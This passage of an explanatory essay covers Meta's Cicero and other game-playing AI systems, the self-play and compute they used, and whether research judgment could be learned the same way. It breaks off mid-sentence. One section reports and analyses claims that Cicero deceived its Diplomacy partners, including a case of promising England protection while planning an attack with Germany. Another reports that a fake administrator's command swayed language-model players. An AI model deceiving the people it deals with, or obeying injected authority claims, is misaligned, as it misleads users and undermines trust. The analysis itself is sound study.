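where τ(a) is the probability that the imitation policy gives to a after the conversation. If the conversation makes one action 100 times less likely than another, Cicero still chooses the less likely one when it is worth 0.003 × ln 100 ≈ 0.014 more, on a scale where a win is worth 1. For its predictions of other players, Cicero uses multipliers between 0.001 and 0.3 instead of 0.003. Messages can therefore have a large effect on what Cicero expects from others but only a small one on its own choice of move.

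One negotiation from the paper shows how these parts work together. Cicero, playing France, is fighting England when both would do better to stop. It proposes a truce so that England can concentrate on Russia and France on Italy. Bakhtin and colleagues compared three possible replies:

- **England accepts if the French fleet withdraws.** Cicero predicts with 85% probability that England will leave the English Channel. It withdraws its fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast.
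- **England refuses because it does not trust France.** Cicero predicts an attack with about 90% probability. It attacks Edinburgh with its fleet and keeps its armies on the coast.
- **England accepts if the French armies leave Kiel and Holland.** The search finds that this would leave France too vulnerable. Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps its armies on the coast.

After each reply, the new plan becomes the intent for Cicero's next message.

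### Rejecting bad messages

Cicero checks each message before sending it. Sixteen classifiers, trained to tell human messages from corrupted or machine-written ones, screen for nonsense. Together they rejected 53% of the messages Cicero generated in its league games. Another filter rejects messages that make Cicero's planned orders seem less likely. In a test, it rejected 65% of the messages that contradicted the plan, but also 24% of the others.

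A third filter targets messages that are true but would harm Cicero's position, such as one that tells a neighbour about an attack. Cicero writes eight candidate messages and estimates how each would change the recipient's orders, and how good the result would be for Cicero. If these estimated values differ enough, it drops the worst three messages and picks one of the rest at random. Experts preferred an accepted message to a rejected one 62% of the time.

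### What self-play contributed

Self-play trained only the value network and a policy network, neither of which reads messages. Bakhtin and colleagues thought simulating conversations during this training would take too much computation. Instead, they kept the players' combined orders close to a policy that imitates all seven players at once. That policy reflects the effects of human conversations without including the words. For example, if Germany supports an attack on Munich, the policy makes France more likely to attack Munich on the same turn.

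In simulated games against six programs that imitated people, Cicero's average score was 32.0%, compared with 25.8% when its value network was trained only on human games. Self-play therefore improved Cicero's strategy, although Cicero learned its language from people.

### The anonymous league

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and games ended after eight game years. Its 82 opponents did not know they were playing a program. None voiced a suspicion during a game, although one did afterwards. Bakhtin and colleagues think the time pressure helped hide Cicero's mistakes.

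Cicero averaged 25.8%, compared with an equal share of 14.3%. Bakhtin and colleagues compare Cicero's score with its opponents' average of 12.4%, but the scores in each game add up to 100%, so a high score for Cicero lowers that average. If Cicero's scores varied as much as Diplodocus's did, the standard error is about 4.5 percentage points. Cicero was very probably well above the league's average, but 40 games are too few to determine precisely how far above.

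Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, which works out to fourth of 46. Among the 19 who played at least five games, it came second to a person whose average score was 35% over 11 games.

Talking also helped Cicero coordinate with other players in the league games. Bakhtin and colleagues counted how often Cicero and another player supported each other's attacks and the supported attack took place. Cicero's final orders produced 2.6 such cases per game, compared with 2.1 for the orders it had planned before any messages. The human players averaged 3.5.

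### More victories, less cooperation

A good league score does not show whether Cicero won through its messages or its moves. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) examined this in 24 new games, each with two to four human players and copies of Cicero in the other seats. The researchers told the players that programs were taking part. The players entered their planned orders before each round of negotiation and marked every message they sent or received as honest or deceptive. The researchers also trained software to extract proposed and promised moves from the messages.

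Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games by chance. Comparing Cicero with people who played the same country is more informative. As Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres and people with 1.0, but as Italy, Cicero averaged 4.1 and people 3.9.

Cicero was less persuasive than people. Persuasion counted as successful if the recipient ordered a suggested move that had not been in their original plan. The rate of broken commitments is the number of promised moves that the sender did not order, divided by the total number of messages.

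| Sender and recipient | Successful persuasion attempts | Broken commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% |

The gap in persuasion may partly reflect distrust of programs. Players knew that programs were present and became quite good at identifying them. They also lied in about 5% of their messages to Cicero, compared with 2% of their messages to other people.

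In another 180 games, all seven players were copies of Cicero, and only three of them could send messages. Those three did best when they could send only messages about moves, which gained them 0.2 supply centres over sending random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centres. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero wins mainly through strategy.

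Meta's simulations suggest that communication matters somewhat more. A copy of Cicero that neither sent nor read messages scored an average of 10.5% against six ordinary copies, about four percentage points below an equal share. The two experiments measure different things, because in Meta's, one silent player faced six that could coordinate with one another, while in the other, most players were silent.

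Neither experiment shows how well Cicero's messages work on people, and tests with simulated partners can be badly misleading. When Cicero sent about four times as many messages, its score against six imitation programs rose from 32% to 50%. Removing its intents, which experts judged had improved its messages, did not lower its score. The imitation programs had learned that friendly players write often, so almost any message made them more cooperative. Against six copies of Cicero, the extra messages made little difference. Tuning a program's messages against imitation programs could therefore just train it to send more of them.

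### Did Cicero deceive its partners?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Each message reflects the orders Cicero plans to give at the time it writes the message. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, says in *AI Finds A Way* that it generally would not lie about what it was doing. But Cicero updates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and it plays the latest version. It can therefore make a promise that matches its current plan, then break it because the plan changes before the end of the turn.

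Critics say this description is wrong. The Conversation's *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans* cites a game from Meta's data in which Cicero played France. Cicero agreed with Germany to attack the North Sea, then told England it would defend England there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany it was ready to attack. The critics call this premeditated deception.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *AI Deception* (2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A program can meet this definition without any intention to lie. Wongkamjan and colleagues found that Cicero broke specific commitments less often than people did, which supports Meta's description. However, only about half of the broken commitments their software flagged were real, and the software could not detect broken alliances or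 promises made over a long conversation. Players thought 14% of Cicero's messages were lies, twice the rate for messages from people, but they were very poor at spotting actual lies.

Cicero's design also allows the behaviour that the critics describe. Its search chooses intended orders only for the current turn, and a model that imitates people supplies them for later turns, so the search does not ensure that Cicero will keep promises about those turns. The filter against contradictions missed about a third of them in testing, and the filter against harmful messages favours messages that lead the recipient to act in Cicero's interest. The evidence supports the claim that Cicero was usually truthful about its next move, but not the stronger claim, which The Conversation attributes to Meta, that it would never intentionally backstab an ally.

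### Language models without special training

In the main benchmark of *Democratizing Diplomacy*, the tested model plays France against six copies of Devstral-Small. The players can exchange three rounds of messages per turn. The models have no special training in Diplomacy, so the software describes the board in text and lists the legal moves. Each tested model plays 20 games, and its score depends on how long it survives, how many supply centres it holds and how early it wins.

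Larger models generally scored higher, but between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid. Results also depended heavily on the prompt, so a low score may reflect the prompt as much as the model's ability. Devstral-Small won nine games out of ten as France, up from three, when new prompts told it to play aggressively.

OpenAI's o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without messages but by only 0.65 with them. *Democratizing Diplomacy* suggests that o3's good relationships made it reluctant to attack its allies. The evidence for this is weak because, judging from the reported p-values, the difference between the two leads is smaller than its standard error.

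In another experiment, a model playing Turkey had to win over six hostile players, all controlled by Mistral-Small. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A command from a fake administrator worked about as often as the best of these methods and improved relations more than twice as much. People would be unlikely to obey such a command, so success in persuading a language model is weak evidence of an ability to persuade people, as is success against Cicero's imitation programs.

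These scores are not comparable with Cicero's 25.8%, because the opponents, game lengths and scoring all differ. *DipLLM* reports a direct comparison in which its fine-tuned language model outperformed Cicero using 1.5% of the data Cicero required. That model learns to choose orders for units, so the result is evidence about strategy, not negotiation. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) uses a language model to label the tactics in players' messages and relates these to success in the game. It notes that earlier work had mostly looked at final results and paid little attention to the negotiations.

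A program can now negotiate in English and finish a game of Diplomacy without needing records of other games, though it still depends on the human writing from which language models learn. These studies have not tested whether such a model, without game records, could match Cicero's results against people. A fair test would put one model among six people, as Meta did with Cicero, and compare its results with and without messages.

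## How much simulated play each system used

AlphaZero learned chess from 44 million games against itself, while OpenAI Five played Dota 2 for the equivalent of about 45,000 years. The table compares the main systems. Their developers reported these figures, except those marked "calculated", which are derived from reported ones. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| System | Simulated play | Human games used | Training hardware and time | Search during play |
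|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (chess) | 44 million games | None | 9 hours, with 5,000 specialised chips playing the games | Yes |
| Libratus | — | None before its match | About 15 million core-hours | Yes |
| Pluribus | — | None | 12,400 core-hours (8 days on a 64-core server) | Yes |
| DeepStack | 11 million solved situations | None | About 1.5 million core-hours (calculated) and half a GPU-year | Yes |
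| ReBeL | 4.5 billion training examples, with repeats (calculated) | None | 720 GPUs generating data (calculated) | Yes |
| AlphaStar | About 1,100 years per agent (calculated) | 971,000 | 12 agents for 44 days, with 32 specialised chips each | No |
| OpenAI Five | About 45,000 years | None | 180 days over 10 months, with up to 1,536 GPUs for learning, 1,440 for choosing actions and 172,800 CPUs | Only to pick heroes |
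| Cicero | — | 125,261 | — | Yes |

The second column mixes several units. DeepStack's situations and ReBeL's examples are not whole games. ReBeL also drew its examples at random from a store of 12 million, so many came up more than once. AlphaZero's 44 million chess games would take people about 5,000 years to play one after another, at an hour each. Self-play would be a poor measure of Cicero's experience, because its language model had already learned from internet text.

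### OpenAI Five and a professional's practice

OpenAI reported in 2019 that its program had played about 250 years of Dota 2 a day. At that rate, the 180 days of training that Berner and colleagues report add up to about 45,000 years of play. The project lasted ten months because the team sometimes had to restart training or undo changes.

The figure of 45,000 years can also be checked against their records. By early April 2019, training had produced about 220,000 versions of the network, with 32 updates per version and between 1 and 3 million decisions per update. At 0.133 seconds per decision, this comes to between 29,000 and 94,000 years of play, so the figure is plausible.

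If a professional has played for 12,000 to 20,000 hours, the comparison is

45,000 × 8,766 hours ≈ 394 million hours

394 million / 20,000 ≈ 20,000

394 million / 12,000 ≈ 33,000

OpenAI Five therefore had 20,000 to 33,000 times as much practice as a professional. At 250 years of play a day, it matched the playing time of a professional's whole career every 8 to 13 minutes. Counting each of its five heroes separately would make the ratio five times as large. The comparison leaves out what people learn away from the game, such as by watching matches or talking to teammates. But a professional's hours cover a game with 117 heroes, while the program learned only 17.

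The usual figure for OpenAI Five's computing, 770 petaflop/s-days, covers only the GPUs that updated the network. These accounted for roughly 30% of the cost, not counting the team's many smaller experiments. The GPUs that chose actions during training games accounted for another 30%, the processors that ran the games for 30%, and everything else for 10%.

### An estimate for AlphaStar

Vinyals and colleagues do not say how many years of StarCraft II their final agents played, but they give enough figures for an estimate. For each agent, the learning system processed about 50,000 steps a second and used each step twice, so about 25,000 of them were new. An agent looked at the game every 0.37 seconds on average. Over 44 days, this gives

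25,000 × 0.37 × 44 days ≈ 407,000 days ≈ 1,100 years

The main uncertainty is whether the 50,000 steps include the repeats. If they do not, the figure doubles. But the estimate fits the hardware. Each agent had 16,000 matches running at once, so at 25,000 new steps a second, each match would have run at about 58% of normal speed, close to the half speed of OpenAI Five's training games.

DeepMind reported that each agent in the version it presented in January 2019 played up to 200 years of StarCraft in 14 days on 16 chips. That is up to about 14 years a day, compared with about 25 for the final agents, which had twice as many chips.

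The twelve agents together played about 13,000 years of StarCraft II, less than a third of OpenAI Five's total. A match lasts about ten minutes, so each agent played close to 60 million matches.

### Why poker uses core-hours

A core-hour is one processor core working for one hour. This unit suits poker because CFR may try several actions at the same decision in a single pass, so there is no obvious way to count hands.

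Years of play would also be a misleading measure for poker because a hand takes so little time to simulate. In 2007, Zinkevich and colleagues ran about 750 deals a second on one core in their simplified game. A person playing 200 hands an hour would need 13,500 hours, or about a year and a half without a break, to play as many hands as that core did in an hour. Pluribus trained for 12,400 core-hours, which would have cost about \$144. If it had run at the same rate, an assumption made only for illustration, its training would have equaled about 19,000 years of human play.

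Training Pluribus took little computation because poker is very quick to simulate, and a hand ends after a few decisions, so each decision's effect on the result is easy to measure. Its blueprint strategy used tables instead of neural networks, and could be fairly rough because Pluribus also searched during play.

Computing a more precise strategy takes far more computation. Cepheus took 900 core-years, or about 7.9 million core-hours, to come close to an exact solution of two-player limit hold'em. Libratus used about 1,200 times as many core-hours as Pluribus, probably in part because it mostly followed its blueprint in the first two betting rounds and so needed a detailed one.

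Measured in core-hours, the video games also required a lot of computation. According to Vinyals and colleagues, running the matches for each AlphaStar agent took the equivalent of 150 28-core processors. For twelve agents over 44 days, that is about 53 million core-hours, excluding the specialised chips. OpenAI Five used between 80,000 and 172,800 CPUs for 180 days. If each CPU counts as one core, the total is between 350 and 750 million core-hours.

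### The need for fresh data

OpenAI Five needed so much play partly because it could use each piece of data only briefly. PPO scores an action by the results that followed, which depend on the policy that was playing at the time. Once the policy has changed, the same action might lead to a different result, and training on the old data can make the network worse.

Berner and colleagues saw the slowdown from data about eight versions old when they held game data in a queue before the network learned from it. They tested this in small runs, at an eighth of Rerun's scale, that covered about the first week of training. In the full system, they aimed for a delay of no more than one version, so the machines fetched new parameters about once a minute.

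Removing the delay completely slowed training. In another test, the system waited for new games after every update, so that all data came from the current policy. The agent needed about as many versions as usual to reach a skill rating of 150, but took nearly three times as long because machines stood idle.

To test the effect of reusing data, the team reduced the number of machines playing games while the learning machines kept working at the same rate. Learning speed halved at two or three uses of each piece of data. At about six uses, the agent seemed to get stuck below a rating of 75, well short of a hand-scripted program's 105. Fewer machines also played fewer different games at once, so lack of variety may explain part of the slowdown.

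The system drew its data at random, so even an average of one use per piece was not quite ideal. If the draws are independent, an average of one leaves about 37% of the data unused and 26% used more than once. Doubling the number of machines lowered the average to 0.57, which cuts the share used more than once to about 11%, and the agent learned slightly faster.

Reuse looks like a way to save money, but OpenAI Five's costs suggest otherwise. Playing the training games accounted for about 60% of the bill. Using everything twice would halve that part and reduce the daily cost to 70%. If training then took twice as long, the total would be

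0.7 × 2 = 1.4

times the original cost. This calculation applies a result from early training to a whole run, so it is only a rough guide. In a setting where each game is expensive and updating the network is cheap, reuse could still pay.

AlphaStar used its data twice. Its developers reduced the harm from old data with V-trace, which gives outdated actions less weight. These reductions multiply over a sequence, so if the current policy is 10% less likely to take each recorded action, the weight after 20 actions is 0.9^20, or about 12%. V-trace makes old data safer to use but also discards much of the information in it. For this reason, Vinyals and colleagues left the correction out when they trained the value function.

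### What search saves, and what it costs

Search gave AlphaZero a training target at every move, so it could learn more from each game than OpenAI Five could. OpenAI Five went through about 10 trillion decision points in its 45,000 years of simulated play, while AlphaZero made about 3.5 billion moves in its chess games.

But AlphaZero also ran 800 simulations before each move, nearly 3 trillion in total. Counting these simulations shrinks the gap between the two programs from a factor of about 3,000 to about 4. Chess and Dota 2 are too different for these ratios to measure the benefit of search, but they do show that search can reduce the number of games much more than it reduces the total amount of simulation.

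This exchange makes sense only if the simulator is fast. A Dota 2 training game ran at fewer than four decisions a second. If OpenAI Five had simulated 800 steps in the game itself before each decision, each decision would have taken over three and a half minutes, and a game of 20,000 decisions would have taken about 49 days.

Search also took up most of the computation in training ReBeL. In each iteration, CFR evaluates every position at the edge of the search, and the iterations must run one after another. Brown and colleagues therefore needed 90 machines to produce data for the one machine that trained the network.

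Search during play adds computation to every decision, though the amount can be small. Moravčík and colleagues report that DeepStack took an average of 3 seconds per action on a single graphics card, while its human opponents took about 15.

### What human games and expert knowledge save

At ten minutes each, AlphaStar's 971,000 human replays contain about 18 years of matches. Each agent played about 60 times as long in the league. The replays still contributed much more than their share of the playing time would suggest, because they supplied strategies that self-play was unlikely to discover.

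Knowledge of a game's structure can save computing. OpenAI Five received lists of numbers describing the game instead of images. Berner and colleagues estimate that drawing every frame would have required many times as much computing. The program also chose an action only on every fourth frame, which cut the number of decisions by three quarters.

Comparing DeepStack with ReBeL gives some idea of how much extra computation a system needs without such knowledge. DeepStack grouped similar hands together and solved the last two betting rounds to the end of the game, so its networks had to learn values at only three stages of a hand. ReBeL did neither and had to learn values at six stages. It used 720 GPUs, while DeepStack used 6,144 processor cores and 20 GPUs to produce its training data. The two programs also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of such knowledge.

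### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent programs are much cheaper to train, though the clearest examples come from other games. According to Sokota and colleagues' figures, training the Stratego program Ataraxos cost at most 1/375 as much as training DeepNash. The Generals.io program needed 28 processor-days, compared with about 17,000 chip-days for AlphaStar's league, partly because Generals.io is a simpler game than StarCraft.

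These figures measure money and hardware. Faster simulators and newer chips can reduce both even if a program plays just as many games and learns no more from each one. The policy-gradient methods behind these programs still need a great deal of fresh self-play data.

Evidence about learning from less data comes mainly from language models. For example, the model in *DipLLM* used 1.5% as much data as Cicero, and Huang and Xiao's coding agents used no replays. Neither figure counts the human writing the models had already learned from, so these results show how little additional data a language model may need for a particular game. They are much weaker evidence of how much experience it takes to learn a game from scratch.

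## Comparing research with the four games

Researchers, like game players, make a long series of choices and often don't find out until much later which were good. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) names three skills that make up research judgment and in which people still have an advantage over AI: choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust, and recognizing when an approach is a dead end.

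A program that learned research judgment the way AlphaZero learned chess would have to carry out very many projects, get a score for each, and learn to predict that score from the state of an unfinished project. The table compares research with the conditions that made this kind of learning possible in games. Whether research meets some of these conditions depends on the field, since proving a theorem has little in common with testing a drug.

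| Condition in AlphaZero's games | In research | Does a remedy from the four games transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees the whole position | Broken, because the facts are unknown | Values that depend on beliefs do; equilibrium mixing mostly doesn't |
| Two opposed sides, whose strategies may cycle | Usually no opponent; rivals partly compete and partly cooperate | Mostly not needed, except for testing the scoring |
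| The result comes soon | Broken, often by years | Shaped rewards do, along with their biases |
| A manageable list of moves | Broken | Yes, a network can propose candidates, as in Diplomacy |
| A fast, exact simulator | Present in mathematics and parts of computing, missing in most other fields | No remedy to transfer, because all four games had one |
| An undisputed result | Present for a proof or a speed test, missing for importance | No remedy to transfer, for the same reason |
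| Human conventions don't affect the result | Broken, because a community partly decides what is important | Imitating people does, but it may limit novelty |

### Hidden facts and rival researchers

A researcher doesn't know whether a hypothesis is true, just as a poker player doesn't know the opponent's cards. In both cases, the value of an action depends on how probable the hidden facts are. Suppose a project uses resources worth 5 units and produces a result worth 10 units only if its hypothesis is true. If the probability of that is 40%, the project's expected value is 0.4 × 10 − 5 = −1, so it isn't worth starting.

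The researchers could first run a pilot study that costs 0.5 and gives the right answer 80% of the time. It comes out positive with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44, and a positive result raises the probability of the hypothesis from 40% to 0.32 / 0.44, or 73%. The full project is then worth about 2.27, so running the pilot first is worth 0.44 × 2.27 − 0.5 ≈ 0.5. If the hypothesis had started at 10%, a positive pilot would raise it only to 31%, too low to justify the project, so the pilot would waste money. A value function for research therefore needs to take beliefs as input, as those of DeepStack and ReBeL do.

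Poker programs also have to mix their actions, because an opponent who can predict them will adapt. In research, deciding to test a hypothesis doesn't change whether it is true. When the probabilities don't depend on the choice of action, mixing cannot raise the expected score, because the score of a mix is an average of the scores of its actions and is never higher than the best of them. Researchers do assign patients to treatments at random, but they do it to keep the groups comparable. Research therefore doesn't need most of the methods for finding an equilibrium, or most of AlphaStar's defence against cycles of counter-strategies.

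A poker program can list every possible hand, but nobody can list every possible explanation of an experimental result, and the true one may be missing from any list. Ataraxos's method of sampling plausible possibilities therefore suits research better than a complete public belief state does, but it can only sample explanations that its network can produce.

Other researchers do adapt, and races for priority are the obvious case. Suppose two laboratories each choose between problem A, worth 3 to whoever works on it alone, and problem B, worth 2. If both choose the same problem, they split its value. When the other laboratory chooses A with probability p, the two choices are worth

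A: 1.5p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 1.5p

B: 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p

These are equal at p = 0.8, so in one equilibrium both laboratories choose A 80% of the time. Each then expects 1.8, less than the 2 it would get by choosing B while the other chooses A. This is a general-sum game with several equilibria, like the two drivers on the narrow road, and a program could not learn from self-play alone which laboratory should give way.

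### Delayed results and citations

OpenAI Five's shaped rewards let it start learning long before a game ended. Research has similar early signals, including benchmark gains, reviewers' scores and citations. Citations accumulate slowly, but years of published papers already have them, so a program can learn to predict them from those papers without waiting for new citations.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They collected 720,341 pairs of papers, each matched by field and period, in which one paper had significantly more citations. They trained language models to read the two titles and abstracts and pick the more cited paper. A model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

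Their best judge, with 30 billion parameters, picked correctly in 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. A pick counted as correct only if the model chose the right paper in both orders, so independent guesses would score 25%. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training, but with 1,000 pairs, a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The judge did just as well on papers published after its training period, scoring 83.1%. It also predicted which of two conference submissions had received higher review scores 88.5% of the time.

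Tong and colleagues then used a smaller judge to train a second model, which reads a paper and proposes a follow-up idea. The model produces a group of ideas for each paper, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. This resembles self-play because the model's ideas compete against each other, so the competition gets harder as the model improves.

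Three other language models preferred the trained model's ideas to the untrained version's for 81.5% of papers, although nobody carried out any of the ideas. But the figure was already 73.0% when an ordinary language model without citation training supplied the rewards. Most of the gain therefore came from training on some language model's preferences, and citations added a smaller part.

*Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) also used citations as a reward, but its model starts from a research goal instead of a paper. To avoid judging ideas with the reward model used in training, the paper compared each idea with historical ideas for the same goal and gave more weight to comparisons with highly cited ones. The trained model's ideas scored higher than the untrained model's, but this score too is an estimate of impact and not the outcome of research.

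A program trained on citations would also learn their biases. Some important papers attract few citations for years, and citation habits differ between fields. Well-known authors and fashionable topics may also draw citations regardless of merit. Tong and colleagues reduced the effect of differences between fields by pairing similar papers. They also tested pairs matched by author and institution or by topic, and training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points. They acknowledge that these controls cannot remove every bias.

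Another problem is that the training data includes only papers about work that somebody finished and made public. A judge trained only on these papers has little chance to learn which attractive ideas fail when someone tries them, and this is a large part of research judgment. Mathieu and colleagues' StarCraft agents had a similar problem because they learned only from recorded games.

### The price of a trial and the reliability of its score

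AlphaZero learned chess from 44 million games. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent, for each research project, six days, \$3,000 of language-model use and computing for its experiments. At that price, the language-model use for 44 million projects would cost \$132 billion, before paying for computing or for anyone to judge the results.

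A program might need far fewer projects than that, especially if it starts from a language model. But even small improvements are expensive to detect. If half of a program's projects succeed and a change raises the rate to 55%, telling the new rate from 50% at 95% confidence takes about

(1.96 × 0.5 / 0.05)² ≈ 384 projects

or \$1.15 million at the same price. AlphaZero's developers could play that many games in moments.

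The score is also less certain than a checkmate. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures are consistent. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers and they disagree on a quarter of all papers, then only the first committee accepts 12.5% of all papers, which is half of its acceptances.

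Random errors like these matter less with more trials, as luck does in poker, but systematic errors don't average out. If reviewers consistently undervalue a certain kind of work, a program that learns from their scores will learn to avoid that work, however many projects it completes.

### Importance as a convention

The importance of a research result depends partly on whether other researchers find it interesting, build on it and agree that it answers a question worth asking, whereas the winner of a chess game doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the moves. A program that learned to do research without any human judgments could produce correct results that nobody else had a use for. It might resemble DORA, which became good at playing with copies of itself but was poor at anticipating human players.

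The remedy in Diplomacy was human-regularized planning, which let Diplodocus depart from human habits when the expected gain in score was large enough. This worked because the rules of the game determined the score. In a system that learns from citations, the reward is a prediction of human opinion, so there is no separate score to show that an unpopular idea is right.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the development of AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue that learning from people has a basic limit, because an agent cannot discover strategies that its human raters fail to appreciate. They write that an agent trained on human reasoning three hundred years ago would have learned to explain physics in Newtonian terms, and nothing in its training would have led it beyond them. People moved on by making predictions, running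 experiments and changing their principles when the results disagreed.

### Can experience and scale supply what is missing?

Silver and Sutton propose letting agents act in the world over long periods and learn from what happens. They call a reward grounded if it measures the consequences of an action instead of an expert's opinion of it beforehand. An agent looking for a stronger material could learn from measured tensile strength, and one working on global warming could learn from carbon dioxide levels. A user could state a broader goal in words, and a neural network would then choose and combine suitable measurements. If the user was dissatisfied with the results, the network would use that feedback to adjust the combination, so a small amount of human judgment could direct a large amount of learning.

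Another suggestion is for agents to learn a model that predicts the effects of their actions, so that they can plan without an exact simulator. MuZero plans this way, but errors in a learned model can lead the search to poor actions.

Their best example is AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for formal mathematics. It started with about a hundred thousand proofs, many written by human mathematicians, and generated a hundred million more using software that checks every step. According to *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest problem in the competition. Together with a geometry program, it matched the score of a silver medallist, though it needed several days of computation.

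OpenAI Five succeeded with a standard algorithm and far more computing power, which is a second reason for optimism. Long research projects might likewise need more experience rather than a new idea. Anthropic adds that most progress in AI is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. It also suggests that AI systems may eventually acquire research judgment, just as they learned to explain jokes.

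The opposing case is that these successes depended on conditions that research lacks. OpenAI Five could play many thousands of games at once, each with an undisputed winner. AlphaProof had a checker that accepts only valid proofs, but people supplied its problems, and the checker cannot assess whether a theorem is worth proving. Kirgis and colleagues argue that agents cannot improve step by step at choosing hypotheses or deciding what evidence would settle a question when no metric measures their progress.

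Silver and Sutton partly concede this, writing that agents trained in games did not move from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones. Their examples of grounded rewards also show how much the choice of measurement matters. Tensile strength is a good reward for someone who already knows that the world needs a stronger material, but it doesn't help in deciding whether to study materials at all. Carbon dioxide levels respond so slowly, and to so many causes, that a single experiment would have no visible effect on them.

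Kirgis and colleagues agree with the optimists that a program that reliably judged research quality could drive quick progress through reinforcement learning. They disagree mainly about whether anyone can build such a program, and about how much of research can advance without one.

### Results where a program can keep score

One of the clearest recent successes comes from the algorithms behind the poker programs. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, set out to find better versions of CFR with AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that improves computer programs by repeated trial. It works as follows:

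1. The system starts with the code for CFR+. The parts open to change are the rules for adding up regrets, turning them into a policy and averaging the policies.
2. It picks one of the programs found so far, favouring those with good scores, and asks the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite it so that exploitability falls.
3. It runs the new program for 1,000 iterations on four small games and calculates the exact exploitability of the result.
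4. It adds the program to the collection if it is valid, and returns to step 2.

In AlphaZero's terms, this is a search with an exact score and no learned value function. The collection of programs improves, but the language model doesn't learn from the search.

The search produced an algorithm called VAD-CFR. Li and colleagues compared it with seven human-designed versions on 18 games, including the four used in the search. It had the lowest exploitability on 15 of them and was in the top three on the rest. At least 11 of those 15 games were not used in the search, so the algorithm's advantage was not limited to the games it was developed on.

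Li and colleagues did, however, remove some of its parts one at a time and measure how exploitability changed in a typical game.

| Change to VAD-CFR | Exploitability on the 4 training games | Exploitability on the 14 test games |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the adjustment for unstable regrets | 7 times as high | 7% higher |
| Remove the delay before averaging | About 180,000 times as high | About 100 times as high |
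| Keep only the three most important parts | 6 times as high | 24% lower |

These figures are converted from the paper's logarithmic scores. The first part helped substantially on the training games but made almost no difference on the others. The delay mattered on all of them. VAD-CFR leaves the first 500 policies out of the average, so poor early policies don't affect the result. Those 500 are half of the 1,000 iterations used for scoring, and the best delay for a longer run might be different.

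The simplified version did better on new games, but Li and colleagues appear to have used results from the test games when deciding what to keep, so the test behind the 24% improvement was not fully independent. The search still found improvements that specialists had missed in a field they had worked on since 2007. But people chose the problem, the score and the part of the code to change, and they noticed that much of the result was unnecessary.

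Anthropic's test of training code has a similar design. Its researchers ask each new Claude model to take code that trains a small AI model and make that code run as fast as possible. The faster code has to pass fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

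Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and that real training runs would not become 52 times faster. Comparing the models with each other, and with a person given the same code, is more informative. The comparison shows rapid progress at a task where, much as in a game, every attempt quickly gets an exact score.

Another Anthropic project gave the agents more freedom. They had to find ways of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. A score of 0% meant the strong model matched the weak one, and 100% meant it matched a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 total hours of work, at a cost of about \$18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also did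 not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so the agents only partly solved the underlying problem despite their high score.

### Results where people have to judge

Kirgis and colleagues tested an AI agent on research that has no automatic score. They gave the agent, which was based on Claude Opus 4.8, the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, and it had to answer each question and write a paper. Some of Kirgis's co-authors had written the original papers with other researchers. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain type of model have changed. The originals were not yet public, so the agent could not have found the answers online or in its training data. Researchers who had written the originals then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

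The two graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including searching the literature, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Both graders found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents' work went wrong when those hypotheses ran into difficulty.

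In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. In the other project, it tried six approaches, rejected all of them within 14 hours, and spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no such method could work. The tests behind these decisions were mostly small and used artificial or hand-picked data.

The earlier point about beliefs shows why this was a mistake. Suppose a hypothesis has a 40% chance of being true, and a small test would detect a true effect only 30% of the time and report a false one 5% of the time. After a negative result, the probability is

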